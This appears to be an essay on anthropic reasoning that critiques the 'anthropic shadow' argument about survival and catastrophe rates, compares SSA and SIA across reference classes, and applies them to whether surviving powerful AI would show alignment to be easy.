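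The prisoner did not know before the shots that he would live, so his survival is new information. The other answer is tempting because it treats "I am alive" as known from the start, which makes the misses certain on either hypothesis and the likelihood ratio 1. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) attributes this reasoning to confusion about which information to treat as background. The article replies to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who had argued that a selection effect invalidates the inference from the universe's apparent fine-tuning for life to a designer. The point about the prisoner holds whatever one thinks about the universe.

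Russian roulette gives the same result with less extreme numbers. Suppose there are two six-chambered revolvers, one with a single bullet and the other with five. You pick one at random, spin the cylinder, pull the trigger and survive. The chance of surviving is five in six with the safer revolver and one in six with the other, so the odds are now 5 to 1 that you are holding the safer one. Players who keep the same revolver for a second round survive both rounds 36 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for players who switch. If survival carried no information, there would be no reason to keep the same revolver. If you survive ten rounds with one revolver, the likelihood ratio is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. You should then be almost sure that you have the safer revolver, but you would still have a one-in-six chance of dying in each further round.

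The prisoner and the player were both alive before the danger and could have worked out the odds in advance. Humanity's position is different for most natural hazards, because nobody was there to forecast the asteroids and eruptions that came before humans evolved. If one of them had been much worse, humans would never have existed. Some researchers think this difference changes how survival should affect our estimate of the danger.

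### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use the title phrase for past catastrophes that nobody could have lived to record. Geologists estimate how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt partly by counting the traces of past events, but an event that wiped out our ancestors would have left no geologists to count it. When Ćirković and colleagues plotted known impact craters by size and age, they found almost no large, recent ones. They warned that giant impactors could still be a serious threat.

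Their simplest model has one period of a million years. An eruption on the scale of Toba, which 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people, has a chance of one half, and humans survive such an eruption one time in ten. To see what survivors would find, imagine 2,200 planets like this. On 1,100 of them there is no eruption and everyone lives. On the other 1,100 there is an eruption, and humans survive on 110. That leaves 1,210 planets with people, and people on 110 of these, or one in eleven, find an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one, the ratio between the true chance and the chance given survival is

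(1 − P + PQ) / Q

Ćirković and colleagues called this ratio the overconfidence parameter, a term also used in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), an earlier version of the argument. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. They concluded that we should have no confidence in past frequencies for events that would certainly kill everyone.

That conclusion affects an argument for the safety of particle accelerators. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out that cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any accelerator can produce, and that both have lasted about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this should not reassure us, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet that had lasted. They made an exception for evidence from elsewhere. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a passing black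 hole by surveying the sun's neighbourhood, and that estimate doesn't depend on the Earth having survived.

Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) had made a similar claim about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They argued that life's survival for almost four billion years does not rule out such an event sterilising a typical region of space as often as every 10,000 years.

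Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's age as evidence that did not rely on survival. If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise early, before one struck. But the Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that this would be surprising if catastrophes came more often than about once every 2.5 billion years, and very surprising if more often than once every 1.1 billion years.

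Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, were less worried about selection. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a natural risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so they treated higher rates as almost impossible. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, they concluded that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

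They then asked how far selection could distort these bounds. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop language and science, so that any species able to date its own fossils will find a long record. If these abilities arrive by a single chance event, the distortion changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, even in the worst case. This is because if species usually died out within a thousand years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would find a short record. The distortion becomes severe if science almost never arrives early, for example because it needs many steps in sequence. In the most extreme case, science always takes the same time, such as exactly 200,000 years, and by their method, having survived that long is no evidence about the risk. They thought such a fixed time was implausible.

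### A reply with volcanoes, coins and a dog

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) rejected the correction altogether. In Thomas's model, Supervolcano, each generation consists of one Earthling. An eruption occurs before each generation with unknown probability P, and people survive each eruption with known probability Q. Jack is the nth Earthling, where n is large. He finds from the geological record that eruptions occurred before a fraction f of the generations, none of them fatal. Thomas argued that Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as if f were the fraction of heads in a long run of coin tosses.

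The existence of an nth Earthling could be evidence that eruptions are rare, because a long line of generations is more likely if they are. The obvious objection is that Jack could not have found a fatal eruption, just as Eddington's net, which could catch only large fish, could not have caught a minnow. But Thomas pointed out that the fish example assumes the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that particular pond, and had made the holes six inches wide, the designer must have known that the pond had no small fish. The angler would then have good evidence that there are none, even though the net could not have caught one.

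To show that it is, Thomas went from coin tosses to volcanoes in steps, changing one feature at a time.

In Ordinary Coin, Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times. If the coin lands heads with chance p, the probability of any particular sequence with k heads in n tosses is

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is highest when p equals k/n, the observed frequency, and the peak gets narrower as n grows. Unless Jacob had already ruled out values near that frequency, he should end up confident that the bias is close to it.

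Barking Dog adds Jacob's dog, Gemma, who has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads. She never barks. If she stays quiet at each head with probability q, the probability that she stays quiet through k heads is qᵏ, whatever the coin's bias. So once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

In The Martians, the tosses become generations on Earth, heads become eruptions and barks become fatal eruptions. The observer is Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She is in Jacob's position except that the number of people who ever live now depends on the outcome. Under some theories of self-locating belief, that difference matters. Thomas answered that if you know a coin's chance of landing heads, your confidence in heads should normally equal that chance, and that it would be strange if this rule failed whenever a toss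 affected the size of the population. He expected this step to be controversial.

The last step is to apply Jill's conclusion to Jack. Although Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth and Jack could not, they can share almost all their evidence. Both know the set-up, the number of eruptions, and that Jack and Jill are the nth Earthling and the nth Martian. They differ only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Whatever the true eruption rate, their shared evidence leaves open the same two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, so learning which is true can't favour one rate over another. If Jill should trust the observed frequency, Jack should too.

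This also resolves the worry about people born after the danger. Unlike Jill, Jack would not exist if an eruption had been fatal, but this gives him no reason to disagree with her about the eruption rate.

### Why the record does not understate the risk 5.5 times

The arithmetic behind the figure of 5.5 is correct. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was one half, and that no eruption had been fatal, he should expect to find eruptions before only one generation in eleven. The formula is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to find the chance, and a frequency of 1/11 does not imply that he should put the chance at one half.

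Thomas explained why with three claims about events that each have a 10 per cent chance of ending life:

- (A) Life's long survival is evidence that such events are rare.
- (B) Given that life has survived, the frequency in the record is evidence for a true rate higher than that frequency.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the whole record supports a true rate close to the observed one.

To illustrate the cancellation, suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods and compares two possible values for the true chance of an eruption in each period, 1/2 and 1/11. As before, people survive an eruption one time in ten.

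| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) No fatal eruption in eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| (B) Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| (C) Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The record favours the lower chance by 72 to 1. One head in eleven tosses of a coin gives the same ratio, and there nobody's life is at stake. Someone who looks only at the second row will think the record understates the danger. Thomas compared this to base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

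The same criticism applies to the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for selection by taking it as given that humans lasted long enough to do science, then asking what the rest of the record adds. But having lasted that long is itself evidence of a low risk. When Thomas included that evidence, the result matched the original estimates, even on the assumption that science takes a fixed 200,000 years to develop. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise took the evolution of observers as given. Thomas calculated that counting survival itself as evidence raises their minimum time between catastrophes, by their 95 per cent standard, from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion.

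The older view still appears in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which estimates how often life reaches each stage of development. The paper states that life's survival on Earth allows no "meaningful deductions" about how probable it was. But a few lines later it makes an inference from survival, setting the chance of extinction at each stage to 10 per cent partly because life came through several mass extinctions and so "proved rather resilient".

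Even without an anthropic shadow, survival can be weak evidence if the record is short. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945. If the annual risk of extinction from them had been 1 per cent throughout, humanity would still have had a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026. Survival therefore favours zero risk over a 1 per cent annual risk by only a little more than 2 to 1. So Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offered no guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face.

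### Near misses

A record of survival may include few near-disasters or many. In Thomas's model, Jack should judge how often eruptions happen from the number that have occurred. Like the dog's silence, the fact that none was fatal adds no information about their frequency. But Jack already knew how deadly eruptions are. People who don't know this can learn something about it from having survived.

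A formula from Ćirković and colleagues separates the two lessons. Let α be the chance of a disaster in each period and β the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability of seeing k disasters in N periods and surviving them all is proportional to

αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

Everything before the multiplication sign concerns frequency and is the same expression as for Jacob's coin. Survival enters only through the last term, which concerns deadliness. So the formula in the paper that defends the shadow matches Thomas's view on frequency.

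Suppose, as Ćirković and colleagues do, that every value of α and β is equally likely at first. The table gives the resulting averages after four periods.

| Record | Estimated chance of a disaster per period | Estimated chance that a disaster is lethal | Estimated chance of extinction per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Four periods, no disasters | 17% | 50% | 8% |
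| Four periods, two survived disasters | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Four periods, four survived disasters | 83% | 17% | 14% |

All three records lower the estimate, because people survived in all of them. The quiet record lowers it most, although it gives no evidence about how deadly a disaster would be. People who have survived many near misses have reason to think that each one was less dangerous than they feared, but also to expect more of them. The same distinction between how deadly incidents are and how often they happen applies to AI systems.

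The separation depends on assuming at the outset that how often accidents happen is unrelated to how deadly they are. If the same carelessness makes accidents both more common and more deadly, learning that accidents are usually survivable is also a reason to expect fewer of them. Counting accidents also leaves out details such as whether a safety system stopped the disaster or someone happened to be in the right place. That difference matters because only the safety system is likely to work next time.

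In some near misses, a coincidence prevents the dangerous event altogether. Suppose engineers are about to start a machine that some people think would destroy the world, and a fault that had a 1 per cent chance of occurring stops it. The fault is no evidence about whether the machine is deadly, because it was equally likely either way. Among survivors, a fault is 100 times as likely if the machine is deadly, since all of them will have seen one, compared with 1 per cent if it is harmless. But people had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving a deadly machine, and this cancels the likelihood ratio of 100 exactly. If faults kept stopping the machine, one should start to suspect a saboteur or bad wiring, which would be a reason to expect another fault rather than to think that humanity's luck was about to run out.

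The result holds even if some events are deadlier than others, or not harmful at all. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* discusses the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which may have had to fall within a narrow range of sizes for humans to evolve. Whether humans appeared would then depend on the history of impacts in a complicated way. But once that history is known, the underlying rate of impacts has no further effect on whether humans appeared, so their appearance gives no further evidence about the rate. The argument does need a complete record. If erosion has removed some traces, survival suggests that there were fewer missing events, which is the opposite of what the shadow would imply.

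### Planning ahead

Another argument against the shadow starts from what a person would want to believe later. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land on the safe side every time. If it lands on the fatal side, you die and the game ends. Before each toss, you state how likely you think the fatal side is, and a friend receives a larger prize the more accurate your forecast is. The friend keeps the prize even if you die.

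Suppose the coin has landed safely ten times, and you had to choose your forecast for this situation before the game began. A fair coin gets through ten tosses only one time in 1,024, so in nearly all the cases where you face an eleventh toss, the coin is the safe one. The forecast of death on the next toss that does best for your friend on average is 1 in 2,050, the same figure Bayes' rule gives. If survival taught you nothing, you would still think the coin as likely to be fair as not, and your forecast would be 25 per cent.

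So a person who cared about accuracy and expected to reason by the shadow later would want to prevent themselves from doing so. In this sense the shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people who use it would, by their own standards, choose in advance not to. The calculation would be the same if the fatal side merely ended the game instead of killing the player.

This argument works best for people who were alive before the danger. Nobody could have chosen a forecasting policy before the first asteroid struck, so in such cases one has to imagine an earlier planner, much as Thomas imagined a Martian. Whether people should generally follow the policy they would have chosen in advance is a larger question in decision theory.

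### What SSA and SIA imply

Thomas's step from the dog to the Martians assumed that the number of observers doesn't matter. SSA and SIA both take that number into account, but neither brings back the anthropic shadow when there is only one inhabited world.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be severe, with a 90 per cent chance of extinction, or mild, with a 10 per cent chance. A billion people live before it, and another billion live afterwards if humanity survives. You find that you live afterwards.

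Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, you would have given each hypothesis a probability of one half before learning when you lived. A severe danger leaves survivors 10 per cent of the time, and a mild one 90 per cent of the time. In either case, if there are survivors, half of all people live after the danger. Learning that you are one of them therefore favours a mild danger by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, and the probability that the danger was severe falls to 10 per cent. Under SIA, you would have started with a probability of about 37 per cent for a severe danger, because severe dangers leave fewer people. Learning that you live afterwards also lowers that to 10 per cent.

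The two rules agree because every history that is still possible contains two billion people. They would disagree if the remaining histories had different populations, for instance if a mild danger also meant a much longer future. SSA would then favour the history with fewer people. This separate effect, known as the doomsday argument, doesn't show that past survival is uninformative.

The anthropic shadow holds in a single world only if we treat survival as guaranteed on every hypothesis. Some of what Burock (2025) says in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* could support this. Burock argues that "I observe" is a precondition of any inquiry and can't favor one theory over another, since every universe we consider must already be compatible with our existence. In one of his examples, a forest holds a pack of either five or ten wolves, and someone has promised to show you a wolf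 in either case, so you learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing one.

Burock does not discuss extinction, but his test seems to count against the anthropic shadow. He says an observation's worth depends on what the set-up guaranteed and what could have turned out differently. The set-up guaranteed the wolf, but not that the prisoner would survive the firing squad or that a volcanic planet would have an nth generation. His main thesis, that selection effects work the same way for balls and wolves as for observers, also fits well with Thomas's. If Burock is right, a fatal eruption should need no more special treatment than a barking dog.

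### If there are many inhabited planets

The best remaining defence of the shadow relies on there being many worlds. Suppose a million planets face the danger from the last example, and it is either severe on all of them or mild on all of them. Either way, some planets will almost certainly survive, so there will be people living after the danger. What you should conclude from being one of those people depends on the rule and the reference class you use.

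| Rule and reference class | Probability that the danger was severe, one planet | Same, a million planets |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10% | 10% |
| SSA, everyone before and after the danger | 10% | 16% |
| SSA, only people living after the danger | 10% | 50% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, survival is uninformative because everyone in the class has survived on either hypothesis. Claim (A) no longer applies, nothing cancels claim (B), and the record would understate the risk, as Ćirković and colleagues said. The wider class restores most of the evidence, because only one person in eleven lives after the danger if it was severe, compared with nearly half if it was mild.

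The narrow class is not absurd, since Bostrom's treatment of the Incubator also separates observers who have learned something important from those who have not. But the narrow class is hard to apply outside a toy model. If it contains only observers at our point in history, we have to decide which aliens are at that point. They might be the ones whose planet is as old as ours, or the ones whose ancestors have had language for as long as ours have. The estimate of the risk could depend on which we choose.

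In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) give a reason to prefer a wide reference class. They study how common life is in the universe, conditioning on everything the reasoner knows while treating that evidence as something that could have been different. They report that their substantive conclusions don't depend on the choice of reference class, as long as the class is large enough. If that result carries over to catastrophes, the anthropic shadow depends on the kind of narrow class that the result excludes.

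Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors accept the anthropic shadow and estimate that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would still leave millions of years. They worry more about what they call anthropic fragility. If the climate has stayed habitable only by luck, it may be close to a tipping point, and a small push from human activity could set off runaway warming. However, a robust climate would also explain the Earth's long habitable record, and would make such a record far more likely on any one planet. Concluding that the Earth is fragile therefore requires either independent evidence about the climate or a way of reasoning in which the planet's long survival doesn't count as evidence of robustness.

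## Does it matter whether survival turned on chance or on a mathematical fact?

Suppose humanity builds AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Humanity survives with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.01 if alignment is hard, and beforehand the two are equally likely. Every planet that faces this danger has the same number of people before it, and the same number again afterwards if the planet survives. You learn that you live after the danger. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01, so by Bayes' rule the odds that alignment is easy should be 90 to 1, a probability of about 98.9 per cent.

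SSA and SIA give that answer only under some assumptions about whether other planets face the same danger and whether alignment could be easy on one planet and hard on another.

### A single world

If Earth is the only inhabited planet, events can go four ways.

| History | Prior probability | Share of all people who live after the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy and humanity survives | 45% | one half |
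| Alignment is easy and humanity dies out | 5% | none |
| Alignment is hard and humanity survives | 0.5% | one half |
| Alignment is hard and humanity dies out | 49.5% | none |

Your evidence rules out the second and fourth histories. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, you multiply the prior probability of each remaining history by the share of people who live after the danger. That share is one half in both, so the odds are 45 to 0.5, or 90 to 1. Under SIA, you multiply by the number of people in your situation, which is also the same in both histories, so the odds are again 90 to 1. SSA gives the same odds if the reference class includes only survivors, because a history without survivors contains nobody you could be.

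The calculation is the same whether a coin toss or an unsolved piece of mathematics decides how hard alignment is. If it is mathematics, two of the table's rows describe logically impossible worlds, but someone who doesn't know which two can still fill it in, as with the calculator and the digit of pi. In Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), a card player who believes that everything that happens is necessary is dealt ten royal flushes in a row. Even if you share this belief, you should suspect cheating. The hands may have been inevitable, but before the deal it was extremely unlikely that an honest deck would turn out to be one that had to produce them. Similarly, if the mathematics makes alignment hard, it always did, and survival was still unlikely.

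### Many planets, some easy and some hard

Now suppose a million planets face the danger, and alignment is easy on half of them and hard on the other half. About 450,000 of the easy planets survive, and about 5,000 of the hard ones. Every surviving planet has the same population, so 90 survivors live on easy planets for each one on a hard planet. You know what the universe contains and are only unsure which planet you are on, so both rules give odds of 90 to 1 that yours is an easy one. Including the people who lived before the danger in the reference class doesn't change these odds, because you already know you are not one of them.

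A story called *The presumptuous philosopher's presumptuous friend* has the same structure. A powerful being builds one hotel with a million rooms and another with a single room, and puts a copy of you and a copy of a philosopher friend in every room. The friend is sure that you are both in the big hotel. You insist that the two hotels are equally likely, bet on it, and then find the atrium crowded with copies of yourself. One reader remarked that you don't need anthropic reasoning to see why the friend was right, because both hotels exist and nearly all the copies are in the big one.

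The mathematical part of alignment's difficulty can't vary between civilisations, since a training procedure that would produce a safe system here would produce one anywhere. But their circumstances can differ, so one civilisation may find a good method early while another has companies that race each other and skip the tests. Chance could produce the same variety even without other planets. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of history. If luck of that sort decides whether researchers find the right idea in time, lucky and unlucky branches both exist, and survivors can ask which kind they are probably in.

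### Many planets, one answer for all of them

The third possibility is that the difficulty of alignment is a single mathematical fact, so alignment is either easy on all million planets or hard on all of them. If it is easy, 900,000 planets survive, and if it is hard, 10,000 do. Both cases leave many survivors, so learning that you are one doesn't rule out either hypothesis.

Under SIA, the odds are again 90 to 1, because there are 90 times as many people in your situation if alignment is easy.

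Under SSA, you compare the survivors' share of the reference class on each hypothesis. One unit here is the number of people who live on one planet before the danger. If alignment is easy, the class of everyone before and after the danger contains 1.9 million units, of which 0.9 million (47.4 per cent) are survivors. If it is hard, the class contains 1.01 million units, of which 0.01 million (0.99 per cent) are survivors. Dividing the first share by the second gives odds of about 48 to 1. If the class contains only survivors, the share is 100 per cent on both hypotheses, and the odds are 1 to 1.

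| Odds that alignment is easy | One world | Many planets, difficulty varies | Many planets, one difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, everyone before and after the danger | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | about 48 to 1 |
| SSA, only survivors | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The last column differs because the universes that are still possible have different populations. Whenever two hypotheses describe whole universes, the two rules are related by

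SSA odds for easy = SIA odds for easy × (size of the class if hard / size of the class if easy)

In a single world, every history that contains survivors has the same number of people, so the fraction is 1. When difficulty varies from planet to planet, there is only one universe and no second class to compare it with. When one fact sets the difficulty everywhere, the fraction depends on the reference class. If the class is everyone, the fraction is 1.01/1.9, which reduces the strength of the evidence from a factor of 90 to about 48. If the class is only survivors, the fraction is 1/90, which cancels the evidence exactly.

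Mathematics matters in this calculation only because a mathematical fact is the same everywhere, whereas the results of chance usually differ from place to place, at least in a universe large enough for both outcomes to occur. A law of physics that made alignment equally hard on every planet would give the same column as a mathematical fact.

The gap between 90 and 48 comes from different starting odds, not from a disagreement about survival. Someone in the third universe who lives before the danger and uses SSA with everyone in the class should start with odds of about 0.53 to 1 that alignment is easy. This is because people who live before the danger make up 99 per cent of the class if alignment is hard, but only 53 per cent if it is easy, which is a form of the doomsday argument. If their planet then survives, they multiply by the full 90 and reach 48 to 1. Under SIA, the same person starts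 at even odds and reaches 90 to 1.

The survivors-only class does not work like this. Before the danger, someone who will later use it can agree that the odds should be 90 to 1 if their own planet survives. After it survives, they put the odds at 1 to 1, although they have learned only what they had already imagined learning.

The figure of 48 also depends on who is counted in the class. If a hundred people live after the danger on each surviving planet for every one who lived before it, and all of them belong to the class, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. If the class instead gains a hundred people who are never exposed to the danger for every person who lived before it, the odds rise to about 89 to 1. The 1-to-1 result depends on the number of planets, because it requires that somebody almost certainly survives even if alignment is hard. The survivors-only class gives about 10 to 1 with ten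 planets, 1.6 to 1 with a hundred, and close to even odds only with several hundred.

Bostrom thought an anthropic argument scientifically respectable if its conclusion stays roughly the same for any reasonable choice of reference class. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on catastrophic risk, uses this test for a similar purpose. The first two columns of the table pass the test and the third fails. So someone who uses SSA and thinks the universe contains many civilisations has no robust answer about the mathematical part of the difficulty.

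### "Nothing else could be observed"

An exchange on LessWrong shows how people reach the 1-to-1 answer in practice. One participant suggested, as a passing intuition, that there is probably some consistent reason AI has not killed anyone off so far, such as the first broadly capable systems turning out not to pursue goals of their own. Another replied that if people solve alignment, this will make it more likely that the problem was easy than that they were lucky or handled it very well. But they haven't solved it yet, so nobody can use that evidence.

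The first participant rejected even the conditional claim. They thought that survival should affect only beliefs about one's own location, not beliefs about logic. They had many worlds in mind, where some branches are certain to solve alignment however hard it is. On this view, survivors learn that they are in one of those branches, but have no reason to change their minds about the mathematics, since they could not have observed anything else. The participant extended this, less confidently, to a universe with a single history, where survival isn't guaranteed but is still the only outcome that anyone could observe.

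These are two different arguments. In the single world, the argument works only if we treat survival as certain on both hypotheses merely because nobody could have observed the alternative. The prisoner before the firing squad was not justified in reasoning this way. With one world and even prior odds, SSA and SIA both give posterior odds of 90 to 1, so neither theory supports this reasoning.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* describes what else would follow from treating one's existence as guaranteed. Astronomers explain why the Earth happens to suit life by noting that there are so many planets that some were bound to be suitable. If our existence could never be surprising, a universe with a single planet that happened to be perfect would explain it just as well as one with many planets. The essay also reports that one commenter at first accepted the consequence for Russian roulette, that a player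 who survives a shot learns nothing about which of two guns was fired. Such a player would have no reason to keep the same gun for a second round, although keeping it is much safer, as with the two revolvers.

The many-worlds argument is stronger, because survivors exist on both hypotheses. Every branch has the same mathematics, so many worlds turn the first column of the table into the third. Even then, the argument works only if everyone in the reference class is a survivor. If the class includes people from before the danger, the odds are 48 to 1, and under SIA they are 90 to 1. The participant's verdict therefore depends on a choice of reference class that no one in the exchange mentions.

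The participant also gave the example of building a device that uses quantum randomness to kill you with a probability of, say, 999 in 1,000. If you switch it on and survive, the participant argued, you shouldn't change your mind about any logical matter, given that you built it correctly. That is true, but only because the example already fixes how deadly the device is. If you instead began by thinking it equally likely that the device works or that a design mistake made it harmless, surviving could change your mind. You always survive a harmless device but survive a working one only once in 1,000 times, so in a single world the odds are now 1,000 to 1 that you made a mistake. With many branches and a survivors-only class, you would have to say that a working device is still as likely as a faulty one. A friend who watched from behind a screen would think it faulty, even though you would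 know nothing relevant that the friend didn't.

Thomas rejects the premise behind both arguments. By the ordinary Bayesian standard, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. The fact that they could not easily have had different evidence "is not important in itself", though the reason they could not have had it does matter. Suppose a researcher, David, finds ten people aged 100 who all eat a Mediterranean diet and have never had a fatal heart attack. If he went looking for centenarians, their survival tells him almost nothing about the diet. If he instead picked the ten at random when they were young, and they all reached 100, he has good evidence that the diet is healthy, even though the dead could not have answered his questions in either study. Using the survivors-only class means reasoning as though someone had gone looking for a survivor and found you. The second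 study is the better comparison in the single world, and also for anyone who was alive before the danger and knew which planet they were on.

### A billion red rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment in which the outcome depends on a mathematical fact rather than chance. Someone looks up a binary digit of pi that neither of you knew. If it is 1, they make a billion copies of you in green rooms and one in a red room. If it is 0, they make one copy in a green room and a billion in red rooms. You wake up in a red room. How likely is it that the digit is 1?

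Yudkowsky could see only two answers that might be coherent, 50 per cent and one in a billion. The total number of copies is the same whichever value the digit has, so SIA and SSA agree here if the reference class includes all the copies. Nearly all the copies would see red if the digit were 0, and hardly any would if it were 1, so the odds are a billion to one in favour of 0. To get 50 per cent, one has to limit the reference class to people in red rooms, or argue that somebody was going to wake up in a red room either way. The many-worlds argument about survival had the same form, since somebody was going to survive either way.

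Yudkowsky's objection to answering 50 per cent starts from a problem in physics. The universe began in a highly ordered state, and the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that this might be an accident, since ordered regions will sometimes form by chance in a disordered universe that lasts long enough. But small accidents are enormously more likely than large ones, and a brain that forms from a few particles, has one thought and dissolves is a far smaller accident than billions of light years of ordered space. If Boltzmann was right, you are probably such a brain and are imagining everything else.

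The usual argument against being a Boltzmann brain is that your experience is orderly. Most brains that formed by accident would see something like static on a television screen, so an orderly view of a room would be very surprising if you were one of them. Someone who answered 50 per cent because a red room was sure to have an occupant can't use this argument, because one of the accidental brains is sure to have exactly your experience. Yudkowsky imagines a friend who keeps predicting that the sky will not turn into green pumpkins and explode, and keeps being right. A person who reasons consistently from the 50 per cent answer would not count this record as evidence against Boltzmann's hypothesis, since somebody was bound to see it under that hypothesis too.

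Bostrom relies on similar cases in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. He points out that in a large enough universe, for every possible observation, some freak observer will make it, including false readings of every instrument. A measurement can support a theory only if it matters how rare the observers who make it would be. So science in a large universe needs something like SSA, with a reference class that includes observers who see something different.

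This raises a difficulty for Bostrom's own solution to the Incubator, which puts people who know different things in different classes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this objection with a case much like Yudkowsky's. God tosses a coin and creates a million people whichever way it lands. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. Bostrom wants someone who sees a red jacket to be almost sure of heads. But if the class contains only people who know that their jacket is red, as it would under his treatment of the Incubator, the probability of heads is only 50 per cent. Carlsmith could find no principled reason to draw the class narrowly in one case and widely in the other.

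A defender of the survivors-only class could reply that the rooms differ from survival, because people in green rooms are there to see green, whereas nobody is there to see extinction. The defender could therefore include people in rooms of both colours in the class, answer a billion to one, and still leave out everyone who lived before the danger. The example of Boltzmann's brains leaves this position open but refutes the broader idea that evidence counts for nothing whenever somebody was sure to have it. That broader idea made the many-worlds argument attractive, and without it the survivors-only class needs some other justification.

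In the end, Yudkowsky was not satisfied with a billion to one either. He admitted he was thoroughly confused about what makes one copy of a person count as much as another, and said he would argue for 50 per cent the next day. That argument concerns how copies should act, so it is about decisions as well as beliefs.

### Counting places instead of people

If narrow reference classes cause trouble, one might make the class as wide as possible. One version of SSA does this by sampling from locations in space and time instead of from observers. Its appeal is that physics doesn't need to treat observers as special, so a rule about where you are likely to find yourself might not need to either. A case posted in the discussion below Yudkowsky's *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* (2008), a post about the Large Hadron Collider, shows what can go wrong with this version.

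In this case, physicists have found the final theory and know how the universe will behave for the next trillion years. After that, it will either end or go on for another trillion trillion years in a state that can't support intelligent life. A hard mathematical calculation would settle which, and each answer starts with a probability of one half. The physicists are about to book time on a supercomputer when a thinker called Presumptuous tells them not to waste their money. Presumptuous argues that the universe contains about a trillion times as many locations if it goes on, but only one location fits our evidence in either case. Finding ourselves there would be a trillion times as surprising in the longer universe, so the universe must end.

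The inventor of the case found this unconvincing. The uncertainty is purely mathematical, and nothing anyone will ever observe depends on which answer is right. It is hard to see how anyone could learn the result of a calculation by considering empty space where they were never going to be. The case was part of an argument for SIA, which keeps each answer at 50 per cent because exactly one location fits our evidence either way. Ordinary SSA also gives 50 per cent, because the extra trillion trillion years contain no observers and so do not enlarge the reference class.

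The rejected rule, however, gives the same answer as SIA when applied to alignment. A dead planet takes up as much space as a living one, so the number of locations doesn't depend on whether alignment is easy. The fraction in the formula is 1, and the odds in the third column are 90 to 1. We should therefore be wary of choosing a rule just because its answer to a single problem looks sensible. Carlsmith objects to reference classes in general because nothing limits them. If the class may include people you know you are not, he asks, why should it leave out rocks, galaxies and electrons?

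### The presumptuous philosopher

The answer under SIA is the same in all three columns, and it does not depend on a choice of reference class. SIA's main difficulty is a thought experiment of Bostrom's. Physicists have narrowed the final theory down to two candidates. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence is evenly balanced, and a simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA would say that the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

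To make the case mathematical, suppose the physicists already have the right equations but haven't worked out all their consequences. The cosmos has the smaller population if a certain long calculation gives an even number, and the larger if it gives an odd number. The philosopher declares that the number is odd, which may seem even worse than the original declaration because it replaces arithmetic with a headcount. Still, a physical observation can be evidence about mathematics if the process behind it depends on the mathematics, and here the number of observers depends on the result. SIA and SSA disagree about whether your own existence is an observation of the right kind. Under SIA it is, because you might not have existed, and a larger population made your existence more likely. Under SSA it isn't, because you were going to be one of the observers however many there were.

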